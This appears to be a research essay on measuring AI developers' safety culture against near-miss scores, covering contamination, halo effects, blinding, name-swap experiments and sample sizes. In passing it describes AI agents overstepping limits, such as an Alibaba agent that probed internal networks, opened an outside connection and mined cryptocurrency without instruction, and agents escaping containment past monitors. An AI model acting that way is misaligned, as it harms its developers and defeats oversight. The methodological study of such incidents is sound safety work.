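A developer usually outlasts its models, so a safety-culture researcher could treat all of a company's near-misses as evidence about the company, regardless of which model version caused them. This makes the sample much larger. Suppose one company averages four near-misses a year and another averages eight. Over seven weeks, the second company has only a 49% chance of having more near-misses than the first, mostly because ties are common. Over a full year, the chance rises to 85%.

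Littlewood and colleagues describe a statistical model with the same structure, which engineers have proposed for nuclear safety systems. Each system has its own unknown failure rate, but the rates all come from one distribution, which reflects how good the development process is. Engineers can estimate that distribution from the records of earlier systems, then use it to help estimate the next system's failure rate. Here, each model version would be a system, and the company's way of working would be the development process.

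Littlewood and colleagues warn that engineers often can't show that software systems are similar enough for this. AI models fit the assumption worse than most software, because the statistical model treats each version as a random draw from the same distribution, while abilities rise from one version to the next. The versions also aren't independent. If a company trains three successive models with much the same data and methods, one flaw may appear in all three, so the researcher has less evidence than three independent models would provide. Adjusting for rising abilities would be hard because there are so few companies and their models improve at about the same time.

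The company's safety practices also have to stay much the same over the period studied. OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, so a survey from June 2026 and near-misses from October may reflect different practices at the same company. Shorter periods reduce this risk but bring back the problem of small numbers, so a researcher might use one-year periods and start a new one after any major reorganisation.

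Some records are more comparable across model versions than others. The probability that an escape would have ended in catastrophe depends heavily on the model. Other facts depend more on the company: whether the promised barriers were in place, how long an alert went unanswered, and whether staff had fixed the weakness behind the previous incident. Researchers therefore have a better case for pooling these facts across versions than for adding up the conditional-catastrophe scores.

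## Would the scores only repeat the judgements behind the culture measure?

Suppose a researcher finds that developers with good culture ratings also have mild near-miss scores. The culture ratings may reflect how the companies actually work. Or the people who rated the culture and the people who scored the events may have read the same news stories and formed the same opinion of each company.

### Contamination and deficiency

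Personnel psychologists faced this problem when they checked tests for choosing employees. A company might check an aptitude test by asking supervisors to rate the people it hired. If the supervisors have seen the test results, they will probably rate the high scorers more generously, and the test will look valid even if it measures nothing useful. Brogden and Taylor classified such faults in *The theory and classification of criterion bias* (1950). They observed that psychologists insisted on validating their tests but put little effort into constructing the criteria they validated them against.

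SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a guide from a professional society for industrial psychologists, adapts their list. Criterion contamination means that the criterion includes something extraneous, and criterion deficiency means that it omits something relevant. The contamination that matters here occurs when a near-miss score partly reflects the culture measure it is meant to check, or the same source of opinion as that measure. A score is deficient if it leaves out part of what a good safety culture should affect, such as near-misses that nobody detected. The list also includes unequal scale units, which the capability-tier weights discussed earlier may well have.

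The culture raters' judgements could contaminate a near-miss score, creating a correlation where no real link exists. This could happen in at least five ways: the same people might do both ratings, both might depend on the same disclosures, a company's reputation might influence both, the scoring rules might include culture, or raters might change the culture rating after an incident becomes known. A deficient score, which misses part of what it should measure, can also hide a real link.

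### The same raters and the same documents

Workplace safety research gives some idea of how much it matters when one person supplies both measures. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations*, summarise three meta-analyses of studies that surveyed employees about how much their organisation valued safety. Better survey results went with fewer accidents and injuries (correlations of −0.22 to −0.39). The survey results correlated more strongly with the same employees' reports of how safely they behaved (0.43 to 0.61).

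Part of that gap probably exists because an employee who wants to give a good impression can do so on both sets of questions. But accidents also depend partly on luck, which makes them less directly related to attitudes than behaviour is, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the shared source.

Outside raters can have the same problem. Collins points out in *Assessing business performance* that for many years Apple came first on all nine attributes, including social responsibility and people management, in *Fortune* magazine's poll of admired companies. He concludes that people who answer nine questions about a company give their general impression each time. An AI expert who rates both a developer's culture and its near-misses could easily do the same.

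Using different raters helps less if they all read the same documents. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reports of AI incidents are increasing, but developers became less transparent about their foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025. Both groups of raters would therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

A candid incident report can improve both a company's culture rating and its near-miss score, because the culture rater sees honesty and the near-miss rater learns that two further barriers were in place. But if the report reveals a missing barrier that a vaguer report would have left out, candour improves the culture rating and worsens the score. The number of incidents a company reports is just as ambiguous, so using the same disclosures for both measures can push the correlation in either direction.

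### Reputation as a hidden common cause

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of a company influences judgements about its particular qualities. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) gives the example of Dell, which *Fortune* ranked first among the world's most admired companies in February 2005. Two years later, with its performance slumping, commentators found complacency and hubris at the company. Someone who rated Dell's culture in both years would probably have recorded a decline, even if people there worked no differently.

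According to an article in McKinsey Quarterly, this effect routinely undermines retrospective interviews, business journalism and business-school case studies. Outsiders would use much the same material to judge an AI developer's culture. Reputation could also affect the near-miss score. If an incident report doesn't mention whether a monitor was running, a rater may assume it was running if the company is known for caution, and that it wasn't if the company is known for haste.

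A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. To keep the signs simple, let a high value be good on both measures, so that a high near-miss value means a safe record. Suppose reputation has a loading of 0.6 on each measure, meaning that each correlates with reputation at 0.6, and that the measures have nothing else in common. The correlation between them is the product of the loadings:

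0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

This is about as strong as the link between safety surveys and injuries, even though the culture rating contains no information about how the company handles its near-misses.

Now suppose that reputation plays no part, and that culture and near-misses have a true correlation of 0.5. Both measures contain random error. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that does not come from such error. If the reliability is 0.7 for the culture measure and 0.5 for the near-miss scores, the researcher will observe a correlation of

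0.5 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.30

The worthless culture rating in the first case therefore has a higher correlation with the scores than the useful one in the second. With reputation loadings of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the correlation would be 0.30 in both cases. A larger sample would make that estimate more precise but would not show which explanation was right.

Schmidt (1999) discusses how measurement error biases correlations, and notes that they are also too low when a sample covers a narrow range. A study limited to the leading developers might have both problems, so a researcher would be tempted to correct for them. The standard correction for unreliability here divides the observed correlation by √(0.7 × 0.5). Applying it to the 0.36 that came from reputation alone gives 0.61, which looks like a strong link.

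### Can a researcher remove the halo?

Researchers had to correct *Fortune*'s ratings for the halo before using them. Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortunes Most Admired Companies*, showed that companies' earlier financial results heavily influenced the ratings, and presented a method for removing that influence. Such corrections generally work by calculating the rating we'd expect from a company's financial results alone and subtracting it from the actual rating.

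A similar correction for AI developers would remove reputation from both measures. If r is the observed correlation, and a and b are the correlations of the two measures with reputation, the correlation that remains is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

In the first case above, r is 0.36 and ab is also 0.36, so nothing remains and the correction works perfectly.

Controlling for reputation works less well if we can't measure it accurately. Companies publish their financial results, but no comparable figure exists for a developer's reputation for safety. Suppose a researcher takes a poll that correlates at 0.8 with the reputation the raters have in mind. Each measure then correlates with the poll at only 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Controlling for the poll leaves a correlation of (0.36 − 0.23) / (1 − 0.23), or about 0.17, so almost half of the false correlation of 0.36 remains.

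The correction can also remove too much. If developers have earned their reputations, reputation is a rough measure of culture, and subtracting it removes part of the real link. In the extreme case, where developers' reputations match their true cultures exactly, the loadings would still be 0.6, the correlation would still be 0.36 and the correction would still give zero, but the link it removed would be real. Brown and Perry had an easier task, because they knew which influence they wanted to remove and could measure it separately.

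### Culture judgements inside the outcome measure

Some scoring schemes include culture on purpose, as the IAEA's does when raters raise an event's level because of a weak safety culture. Others include it less obviously, because the near-miss score and the culture measure use the same fact. For example, if the culture measure counts late repairs and near-miss raters treat an unfixed fault as a missing barrier, one late repair worsens both. They will then tend to correlate even if late repairs never cause an incident.

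Morrow and colleagues compared a safety-culture survey with outcome measures, only some of which contain judgements about culture. They worked for the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body. The survey, from the summer of 2010, covered 63 of the 65 nuclear sites then operating in the United States. Usable answers came from 2,876 workers, an average of 46 per site. The final version had 60 questions, such as whether nuclear safety takes priority over production goals at the respondent's station. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average with eleven performance indicators for 2010 and 2011, none of which was a precursor score.

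Several indicators came from inspectors' opinions about what caused a fault. When NRC inspectors find a fault, they can attach a "cross-cutting aspect" to it, the broader weakness they think contributed most. For example, if a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, the inspector may blame poor control of work across the plant. Morrow and colleagues describe these categories as conceptually related to safety culture. They also drew some of the original survey questions from the NRC's inspection programme, so the survey and the inspectors' categories are partly based on the same idea of good culture.

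The table shows each indicator's correlation with the overall survey score. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey results had fewer problems. Correlations stronger than about 0.25 are statistically significant.

| Indicator | What it depends on | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings with any cross-cutting aspect | Inspectors' judgement | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Findings blamed on human performance | Inspectors' judgement | −0.28 | −0.12 |
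| Findings blamed on poor handling of known problems | Inspectors' judgement | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Repeated themes that the plant is not dealing with well | NRC staff's judgement | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Level of NRC oversight | Findings and plant data | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | Complaints from site workers | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | A judgement about the cause | −0.36 | −0.22 |
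| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | A count | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | Measurements | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | Measurements | −0.11 | −0.31 |
| Workplace accidents | A count | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The first four rows depend most directly on NRC judgements about culture. Their average correlation weakened from −0.32 in 2010 to −0.21 in 2011. The last four rows need no such judgement, and their average correlation strengthened from −0.19 to −0.32. The survey's strongest correlation in either year was with the 2011 chemistry measurements. If the survey had merely repeated the inspectors' opinions, its correlations with measures like chemical impurities should have been the weakest.

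This is modest evidence that a culture survey can contain information beyond the opinions of outside raters. It is modest because, with 63 sites, each correlation could easily be off by 0.2, and the indicators within each group overlap. A well-funded plant might also have both happier workers and cleaner pipes. And since the survey ran from June to August, some of the 2010 shutdowns had already happened when workers answered it.

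The link with allegations has a different weakness, because workers both answered the survey and made the allegations. Together, the nine parts of the survey accounted for 48% of the variation between sites in the number of allegations in 2011, although nine sets of random numbers would account for about 15% with this many sites.

Morrow and colleagues warn that a single survey can't show that culture caused the performance, and they did not observe any plant's culture improving. Even so, practitioners sometimes treat their study as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture improves. Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cite it for this, along with two of the meta-analyses.

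### When an incident changes the culture rating

An incident may affect culture ratings made after it. In this invented example, four developers have equally good cultures, and outside experts rate each of them 6 out of 10 in June. In July, an agent escapes at one of them through bad luck. In August, the experts lower that developer's rating to 4 and keep the others at 6.

| Developer | June rating | July near-miss score | August rating |
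|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 1,000 | 4 |

The August ratings have a perfect negative correlation with the near-miss scores, although culture had nothing to do with the escape. The June ratings were all the same, so they could not have predicted anything.

In a comparable case from business research, a 2003 University of Maryland study found that companies' financial performance predicted employee satisfaction better than satisfaction predicted performance, according to the magazine CFO. Insiders' opinions may therefore be as sensitive to results as outsiders' are.

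The evidence is mixed on whether safety climate (employees' shared view of how much their organisation values safety) predicts injuries better than injuries predict safety climate. The meta-analysis by Beus and colleagues (2010) found a correlation of −0.24 between an organisation's safety climate and its injuries across 11 studies, but injuries predicted later climate ratings better than climate ratings predicted later injuries. Clarke's 2006 meta-analysis suggests the opposite. According to Morrow and colleagues, it found an average correlation of 0.22 in 25 studies that looked back at earlier accidents and 0.35 in six that recorded accidents after the survey, though six studies are too few to settle the question.

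Studies that follow the same workplaces over time are also inconclusive. Morrow and colleagues describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin (2006), in which a group's safety climate predicted its members' motivation to work safely, and this in turn influenced their behaviour. Behaviour predicted the next year's accident rate, but climate did not. Another study, by Mearns and colleagues (2003), found correlations in the expected direction on offshore oil and gas installations, stronger in the first year than in the second. With only 13 installations, none was statistically significant.

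AI incidents could affect culture ratings more than workplace injuries do, because a single incident can dominate the news for weeks. After July 2026, few experts could rate OpenAI's culture without thinking of the Hugging Face breach.

### Incidents as inputs to the AI Safety Index

A researcher without access to staff surveys might instead use a public rating of developers, such as the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before 4 June 2026. Seven experts assign the grades, each in the areas they know.

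Incidents, including near-misses, can directly affect these grades, because for this edition the institute added an indicator for publicly reported incidents with serious potential or actual harm. In one incident at Alibaba, an agent called ROME began probing internal networks during a training run, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, all without being instructed to. A firewall, rather than the research team, caught it. Anyone running a near-miss programme would want to score this event, but the institute's reviewers had already considered it when they graded Alibaba, and they gave the company credit for dealing with it properly.

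Another indicator, on reporting culture, is the closest the index comes to a culture measure. It draws on documented whistleblowing cases, agreements that stop former staff from criticising the company, and departures linked to safety. Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but reviewers lowered its grade because the company had enforced an agreement against criticism. So this indicator also depends on known events, though not on near-misses involving an AI system.

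The indicator for safety incidents is one of nine in its area, and with equal weights it would make up just under 2% of the overall grade. But reviewers choose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. It also reports that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong test results. Outside researchers can't calculate how much the incidents affected a grade, so they can't subtract that effect.

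These are the grades in the two most relevant areas. Governance includes reporting culture, and current harms includes safety incidents.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| Meta | D+ | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | F | C− |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F |

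If we convert the letters to grade points, the two columns correlate at about 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. This may be because better governance reduces harm. But it could also be because the institute collected the evidence for both columns, and some of the same reviewers may have graded both. Still, Z.ai failed on governance and did better than Meta on current harms, so the reviewers did not just grade one overall impression twice.

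Missing evidence affected some of the governance grades. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. A near-miss rater with no incident reports from a secretive company would likewise have to choose whether to treat the lack of reports as a clean record or as missing data.

The index is probably deficient (it misses part of safety culture) as well as contaminated. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe from outside.

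The incidents of July 2026 came after the cut-off date, so they can't have influenced the summer grades. They will presumably influence the next edition, since the institute publishes two a year. Comparing that edition's grades with near-miss scores for 2026 would then be partly circular, because the same incidents would affect both.

### What a contaminated criterion can still show

Raters may also agree because they are right. Suppose an expert knows that engineers at one company often switch off a monitoring system to save time. The expert should rate the company's culture low and doubt that the monitor would have stopped an escaped agent. The same knowledge affects both judgements, but it concerns a real cause of both weak culture and dangerous near-misses.

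A programme could forbid its near-miss raters from using such knowledge, but they would then have to count the monitor as a working barrier. This would remove the contamination but make the score deficient, because it would leave out the main reason the next escape might succeed. A researcher checking a culture survey might still prefer a narrower score that omits some real danger but depends less on opinion.

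Even scores contaminated by reputation can help identify a bad culture measure. If reputation alone should produce a correlation of 0.36 between the measure and the scores, a correlation of zero counts against the measure. Either the measure doesn't reflect reputation as expected, or its real link with near-misses is the opposite of what a good measure would have. A correlation of 0.36 would be little evidence that the measure is good, because a worthless measure could produce it through reputation alone.

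Failing to find a correlation would be limited evidence because it could happen by chance. With nine companies, even if the true correlation were the expected 0.36, the measured one would be zero or below about 18% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 22 companies, far more than the number training the most capable models.

The test is also easy to pass only if the contamination favours companies with good culture ratings. Some contamination works against them. For example, a cautious developer may declare a capability threshold early and so raise its own near-miss scores. Openness can have the same effect. Suppose open companies get better culture ratings, with a loading of 0.5, but worse near-miss records because more of their incidents become known, with a loading of −0.5. This adds 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25 to the correlation we'd expect without any real link. If openness is unrelated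 to reputation, that correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.11. A result of zero would then be close to what we'd expect from contamination alone, so it would no longer count against the culture measure.

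## How could one test whether the scores add independent information?

Reputation alone can make near-miss scores correlate with culture ratings, so a study needs to keep raters' opinions of a company out of the scores or measure how much of each score only repeats those opinions.

Such a study could start now, because its first two parts need only written descriptions of events and people to rate them. The later parts need records that developers hold. Nobody is known to have run such a study on AI near-misses, so all the AI results in this section are invented.

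### Scoring events without the developer's name

An editor copies the facts of each event onto a standard form: what access the agent had, what it did, which barriers failed and which still worked. The editor leaves out the names of the developer and the model, and any term that only one company uses, such as its own label for a capability level. The editor also removes signs of culture, such as an apology or a remark that staff had complained, but keeps facts about barriers. If a monitor was down because of an overdue repair, the form lists the monitor as down and omits the reason. The description stops before the outcome, since a near-miss score shouldn't depend on how the event happened to end.

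Raters who haven't seen the culture data then score the forms, along with the anchor events that keep panels comparable. The researchers who hold the culture data don't see the scores until both the scores and the culture data are final.

Some events are too famous to disguise. Nearly all AI experts would recognise the Hugging Face breach, for example. Raters should therefore guess the developer after each score, to check whether the blinding worked. With eight developers, random guesses would be right one time in eight, so if raters are right 60% of the time, the blinding has failed. Dropping every event they recognise would remove many of the most serious ones, so it's better to report results with and without them. Analysts from nuclear power or aviation might recognise fewer events, but they would also know less about what an AI agent can do.

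Medical trials give some idea of how much blinding matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that whether the people assessing patients knew who received the treatment made almost no difference when researchers pooled all kinds of outcome. But for yes-or-no outcomes that depend on judgement, the odds ratio in trials without blinding was 0.64 times that in blinded trials (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the treatments looked considerably better than they should have. That figure comes from one underlying study. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds a bias in the same direction but rates most of the evidence as low in certainty. A judged near-miss score is closer to the subjective outcomes, so I'd expect blinding to matter.

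Raters who can't see the name may still disagree. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, doctors reviewing the same cases agreed 92.9% of the time on whether avoidable harm had occurred, but their kappa was only 0.12. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 92% agreement, because nearly all the answers were the same. Raters scoring a set of mostly trivial AI near-misses would show the same misleadingly high agreement.

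Agreement on severity varies a lot between scales. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* reports agreement of 0.21 on the harm from patient-safety incidents, and cites 0.45 and 0.48 from similar studies. *Prospective assessment of inter-rater reliability of a neonatal adverse event severity scale* reports 0.69 for medical complications in newborns, and 0.80 for those with their own written criteria. Written criteria for each common type of AI near-miss would probably help too, as would more raters. If a single rater's score has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five independent raters' scores has a reliability of 5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or 0.68, but averaging can't remove an opinion that all five share.

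### Showing the same event under different names

A researcher can test how much a developer's name affects the scores by showing raters the same event under different developers' names, assigned at random. Since nothing else differs, any difference in average score beyond chance must come from the name.

The closest published experiment concerns scientific peer review. A journal editor sent reviewers a finance manuscript by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute, showing only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) compared 313 reviews and reports that 23% of reviewers recommended rejection when they saw Smith's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw Inoua's. The contrast between the authors was extreme and the experiment used only one manuscript, so the effect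 of developers' names could be much smaller.

Near-miss raters should agree to take part before they see any names, as the 313 reviewers in that experiment did by accepting an invitation that named no author. In another version, the invitation named Inoua, and the reviewers who accepted it were milder, which hid part of the effect. The paper was also not online, so reviewers couldn't look up its author. Using invented events would have the same advantage.

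Similar experiments on medical incidents have varied the patient's outcome rather than the hospital's name. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025, *Investigators are human too*) showed 212 people three incidents that ended in little or no harm, severe harm or death, with the events otherwise identical. On a five-point scale, the average rating of staff responsibility rose from 2.99 with little or no harm to 3.25 with death, and the importance of investigating rose from 4.09 to 4.73. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was did not change. People with expertise in patient safety showed the same biases less strongly.

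The effect can be larger among professionals grading somebody's work. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 supervisors of trainee doctors graded the same decisions at 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on aviation incidents.

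An AI version could use 40 invented events and 40 raters. Each event would have two versions, one naming a developer with a good reputation for safety and one naming a developer with a poor reputation. Each rater would score 20 events, half under each name, and never see both versions of an event. This would give ten scores per version, or 800 in all. The researchers should tell raters beforehand that some details are fictional and identify those details afterwards, because a false story about a real company could spread.

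Suppose the scores average four times as high under the poor name. With plausible scatter (a standard deviation of 1.2 powers of ten between scores of the same version, and of 0.5 in the name's effect between events), the 95% interval for this ratio runs from about 2.4 to 6.7. With only three events, it would run from about 1.1 to 15 even with an unlimited number of raters, because the name matters more for some events than for others. The experiment therefore needs many events as well as many raters, but two developers' names are enough.

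An effect that looks negligible in single scores can become serious when scores are averaged. In this example, the name moves a score by 0.3 powers of ten either way. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten for other reasons, the name explains only about 4% of their variation. If the researcher averages 20 events per company, the standard deviation from other causes shrinks to 1.5/√20, or about 0.34, but the shift from the name stays at 0.3. If the companies don't truly differ, the name then explains about 44% of the variation between their averages. That is a loading of 0.67, slightly more than the 0.6 assumed earlier for reputation.

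The experiment can also show how reputation influences the scores. Half the forms could state whether each barrier was working, and the other half could leave one barrier out. If the organization's name affects scores only when a barrier is missing from the form, raters are using reputation to guess the missing information, and better incident records would solve the problem.

### Measuring culture before the events

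Culture ratings may fall after a well-known incident, even if the near-miss raters don't see names. The researcher should therefore collect the culture data first, deposit them with a third party, and score only events that begin afterwards.

The list of events has to stay open for some months after the study period ends. A list for July 2026 that closed in August would have omitted Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip, which Anthropic found only in late September. Closing the list early generally favours the companies that are slowest to notice their own near-misses.

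With this order, the scored events cannot have changed the culture ratings, but a company's lasting reputation could still influence both the ratings and the scores. A company that experts admire in January will probably still be admired in December, so the later events also need to be scored blind.

### Comparing judgement with replays and barrier counts

Blind raters might still share a mistaken idea of what makes a near-miss dangerous. To check this, researchers can measure the same events in other ways. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two properties by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. If researchers measure only one property, a high correlation between two methods might mean that both measure it well or that both pick up the same irrelevant influence.

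Suppose researchers measure weak containment and weak detection in 100 near-misses, using three methods. Containment is weak if the agent could easily have gone further, and detection is weak if the developer could easily have missed the event. Raters judge both properties from the blinded forms. Researchers also replay the events and record how often the agent goes further and how often the monitor fails to raise an alert. Finally, investigators use logs and access permissions to count the missing containment and detection barriers. High values mean weak protection on every measure, and bold marks correlations between two methods of measuring the same property.

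| | Containment, judged | Detection, judged | Containment, replay | Detection, replay | Containment, count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, judged | 0.70 | | | | |
| Containment, replay | **0.45** | 0.25 | | | |
| Detection, replay | 0.20 | **0.25** | 0.20 | | |
| Containment, count | **0.50** | 0.30 | **0.55** | 0.15 | |
| Detection, count | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.15 | **0.50** | 0.25 |

Campbell and Fiske's most basic requirement is that the bold figures be clearly above zero, because different methods of measuring the same property should agree. The figures here meet this requirement, though only weakly for judged detection.

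A bold figure should also be higher than the correlations between different properties measured by the same two methods. Judged containment passes, because its correlation with the replays of containment is 0.45, which is higher than both 0.25 and 0.20. Judged detection fails, because it correlates at 0.25 with the replays of both detection and containment. The raters seem to know something specific about containment but not about detection.

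A stricter requirement is that a bold figure exceeds the correlation between two different properties measured by the same method. The raters do badly on this requirement because their two judgements correlate at 0.70, although the two properties correlate at only 0.20 in the replays and 0.25 in the counts. The raters are probably giving a general impression of each event twice. Campbell and Fiske's last requirement, that the properties have the same pattern of correlations under every method, is useful only with a third property.

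Real tables are often worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates. Ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. With only the ratings, the researchers could have mistaken the 0.74 for a discovery about children's characters.

The methods also have to be reasonably independent. The raters read a list of barriers on each form, so their scores will correlate with the barrier counts even if the raters add no insight. Agreement with the replays is better evidence, provided that the raters haven't seen the replay results. With 100 events, each correlation could be off by nearly 0.2. The gap between 0.45 and 0.25 for the containment replays is still unlikely to be chance, because both figures come from the same events and the two judgements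 are closely correlated. But for judged detection, where both figures are 0.25, the true correlations could differ by 0.2, and it would take more events to find that difference.

The culture measure can then go into the same kind of table, with averages for each team or company instead of single events. If it correlates with the judged scores but not with the replays or the barrier counts, the correlation probably exists because experts' opinions of the developer influenced their scores. Those opinions can't affect how a replayed agent behaves.

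### Events that began with a contractor

Epidemiologists sometimes use a negative control to look for bias, checking for an association where no real effect should exist. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for the usual version. The control must have no causal link with the variable under study, and the same biases must affect both the control and the main comparison.

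Near-misses that begin with an outside contractor come close to meeting these conditions. Suppose several developers hire the same testing company, and its misconfigured machines give the developers' agents access to the internet, much as in Anthropic's 2026 incidents. A developer's culture did not cause the misconfiguration, but raters who see the developer's name may still let its reputation affect their scores. If culture ratings correlate at 0.40 with scores for the developers' own events and at 0.36 with scores for the contractor events, most of the first correlation probably reflects reputation. If the second correlation is close to zero, reputation is a less likely explanation for the first.

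However, a careful developer would check the contractor's machines and have other barriers ready if they failed. Culture may therefore affect these events, and that real effect would look like an echo. Raters may also blame the contractor and think less about the developer, which would hide an echo that affects other events. Bots and colleagues warn that researchers can't verify that a control shares the biases of the main comparison. They cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why they assumed the biases were shared.

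Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as no association. If they choose any correlation between −0.1 and 0.1, showing that the true value lies in that range would take nearly 400 units even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, and there won't be that many contractor events. Scoring each contractor event both with and without the developer's name would make the control more useful. If hiding the names removes the correlation, reputation was probably producing it.

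### Why adjusting for reputation isn't enough

Leaving the names visible, surveying experts about each developer's reputation, and adjusting for it with the partial-correlation formula given earlier would be easier, but would leave part of the false correlation in place because the survey measures reputation imperfectly. With the earlier loadings of 0.6 and a survey reliability of 0.7, adjustment reduces the false correlation from 0.36 to about 0.14. A larger sample would not remove the remaining correlation, but would make it more likely to appear statistically significant. The table shows how often a standard test at the 5% level would declare it significant.

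| Units in the study | Chance of wrongly finding a link after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6% |
| 85 | 26% |
| 400 | 82% |

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem using ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data the two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for recorded temperature removed the correlation, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt left 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times with 120 days each, the false link remained significant 92% of the time.

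Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly account for measurement error. These models can keep false findings at the intended rate if their assumptions hold, but they often need surprisingly large samples, and eight developers would be far too few. Blinding the raters avoids the need to measure reputation.

### How many developers, teams and events?

With eight developers, a correlation has to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study will get a significant result only about one time in ten, and the published figure will then be more than twice the true one. A null result is equally weak evidence, because a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

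Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability takes about 85 units. There aren't 85 frontier developers, so the units would have to be teams or projects. Suppose each of eight developers has 12 teams that test or run agents, which makes 96. Teams at one company share managers, tools and rules, so they are not 96 independent observations. The effective number is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂)

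N is the number of teams and m is the number per company. ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the variation in culture and in near-miss scores that lie between companies rather than within them. If these shares are 0.5 and 0.3, the 96 teams provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. With eight companies, adding more teams can't raise this effective number above 8 / (0.5 × 0.3), or about 53.

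Comparing teams only with others at the same company avoids much of this problem. The researcher subtracts the company's average from each team's culture rating and near-miss score. This removes everything a company's teams share, including its public reputation and, if they all work with the same model, that model's capability. The 96 teams would then be just enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 within companies. But the result would show only whether the culture measure can distinguish teams within a company, and a survey that does this well might still be poor at comparing OpenAI with Anthropic.

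Teams also have few near-misses. If a company has eight near-misses a year, spread at random over 12 teams, about half the teams will have none. The researcher would need several years of data or would have to include minor events. Someone has to decide which team each event belongs to. If one team's agent gets past a filter that another team maintains, a manager might assign the event to whichever team already has the worse reputation. A fixed rule is safer, such as always choosing the team that ran the agent.

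### Which results would matter?

The researchers should set their limits before they see any data. The limits in this table are examples.

| Test | Supports using the scores | Counts against | Uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping names | The whole interval lies below a 1.5-fold difference | The whole interval lies above a 3-fold difference | The interval includes both no difference and a 3-fold one |
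| Hiding names | The correlation with culture stays about the same | The correlation disappears | Raters correctly guess most of the developers |
| Replays and barrier counts | Judged scores match them best on the same property | Judged scores match only one another | Few of the models still exist to replay |
| Contractor events | Little correlation with culture, but a clear one for developers' own events | As strong a correlation as for developers' own events | Only a handful of such events |

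A bad result from swapping or hiding names would undermine only the scores from raters who can see the names, so the blinded scores might still be usable. Poor agreement with the replays would be more damaging, because it would mean that even blind raters can't tell how close an event came to going further.

The name-swapping test and the comparison of scores with replays and barrier counts don't use the culture data, so the researchers should finish both before they look at any correlation with culture. Otherwise they could reject any criterion on which a favourite survey did badly. The other two tests compare such correlations, so they have to come later. If the blinded scores match the replays well but the survey still fails to predict later events, the problem is more likely to be the survey than the scores, provided that the study was large enough to detect a link. With 85 independent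 units, a measured correlation of zero would make a true correlation above about 0.2 unlikely. With only eight developers, the result would look much the same whether the survey was useless or excellent.
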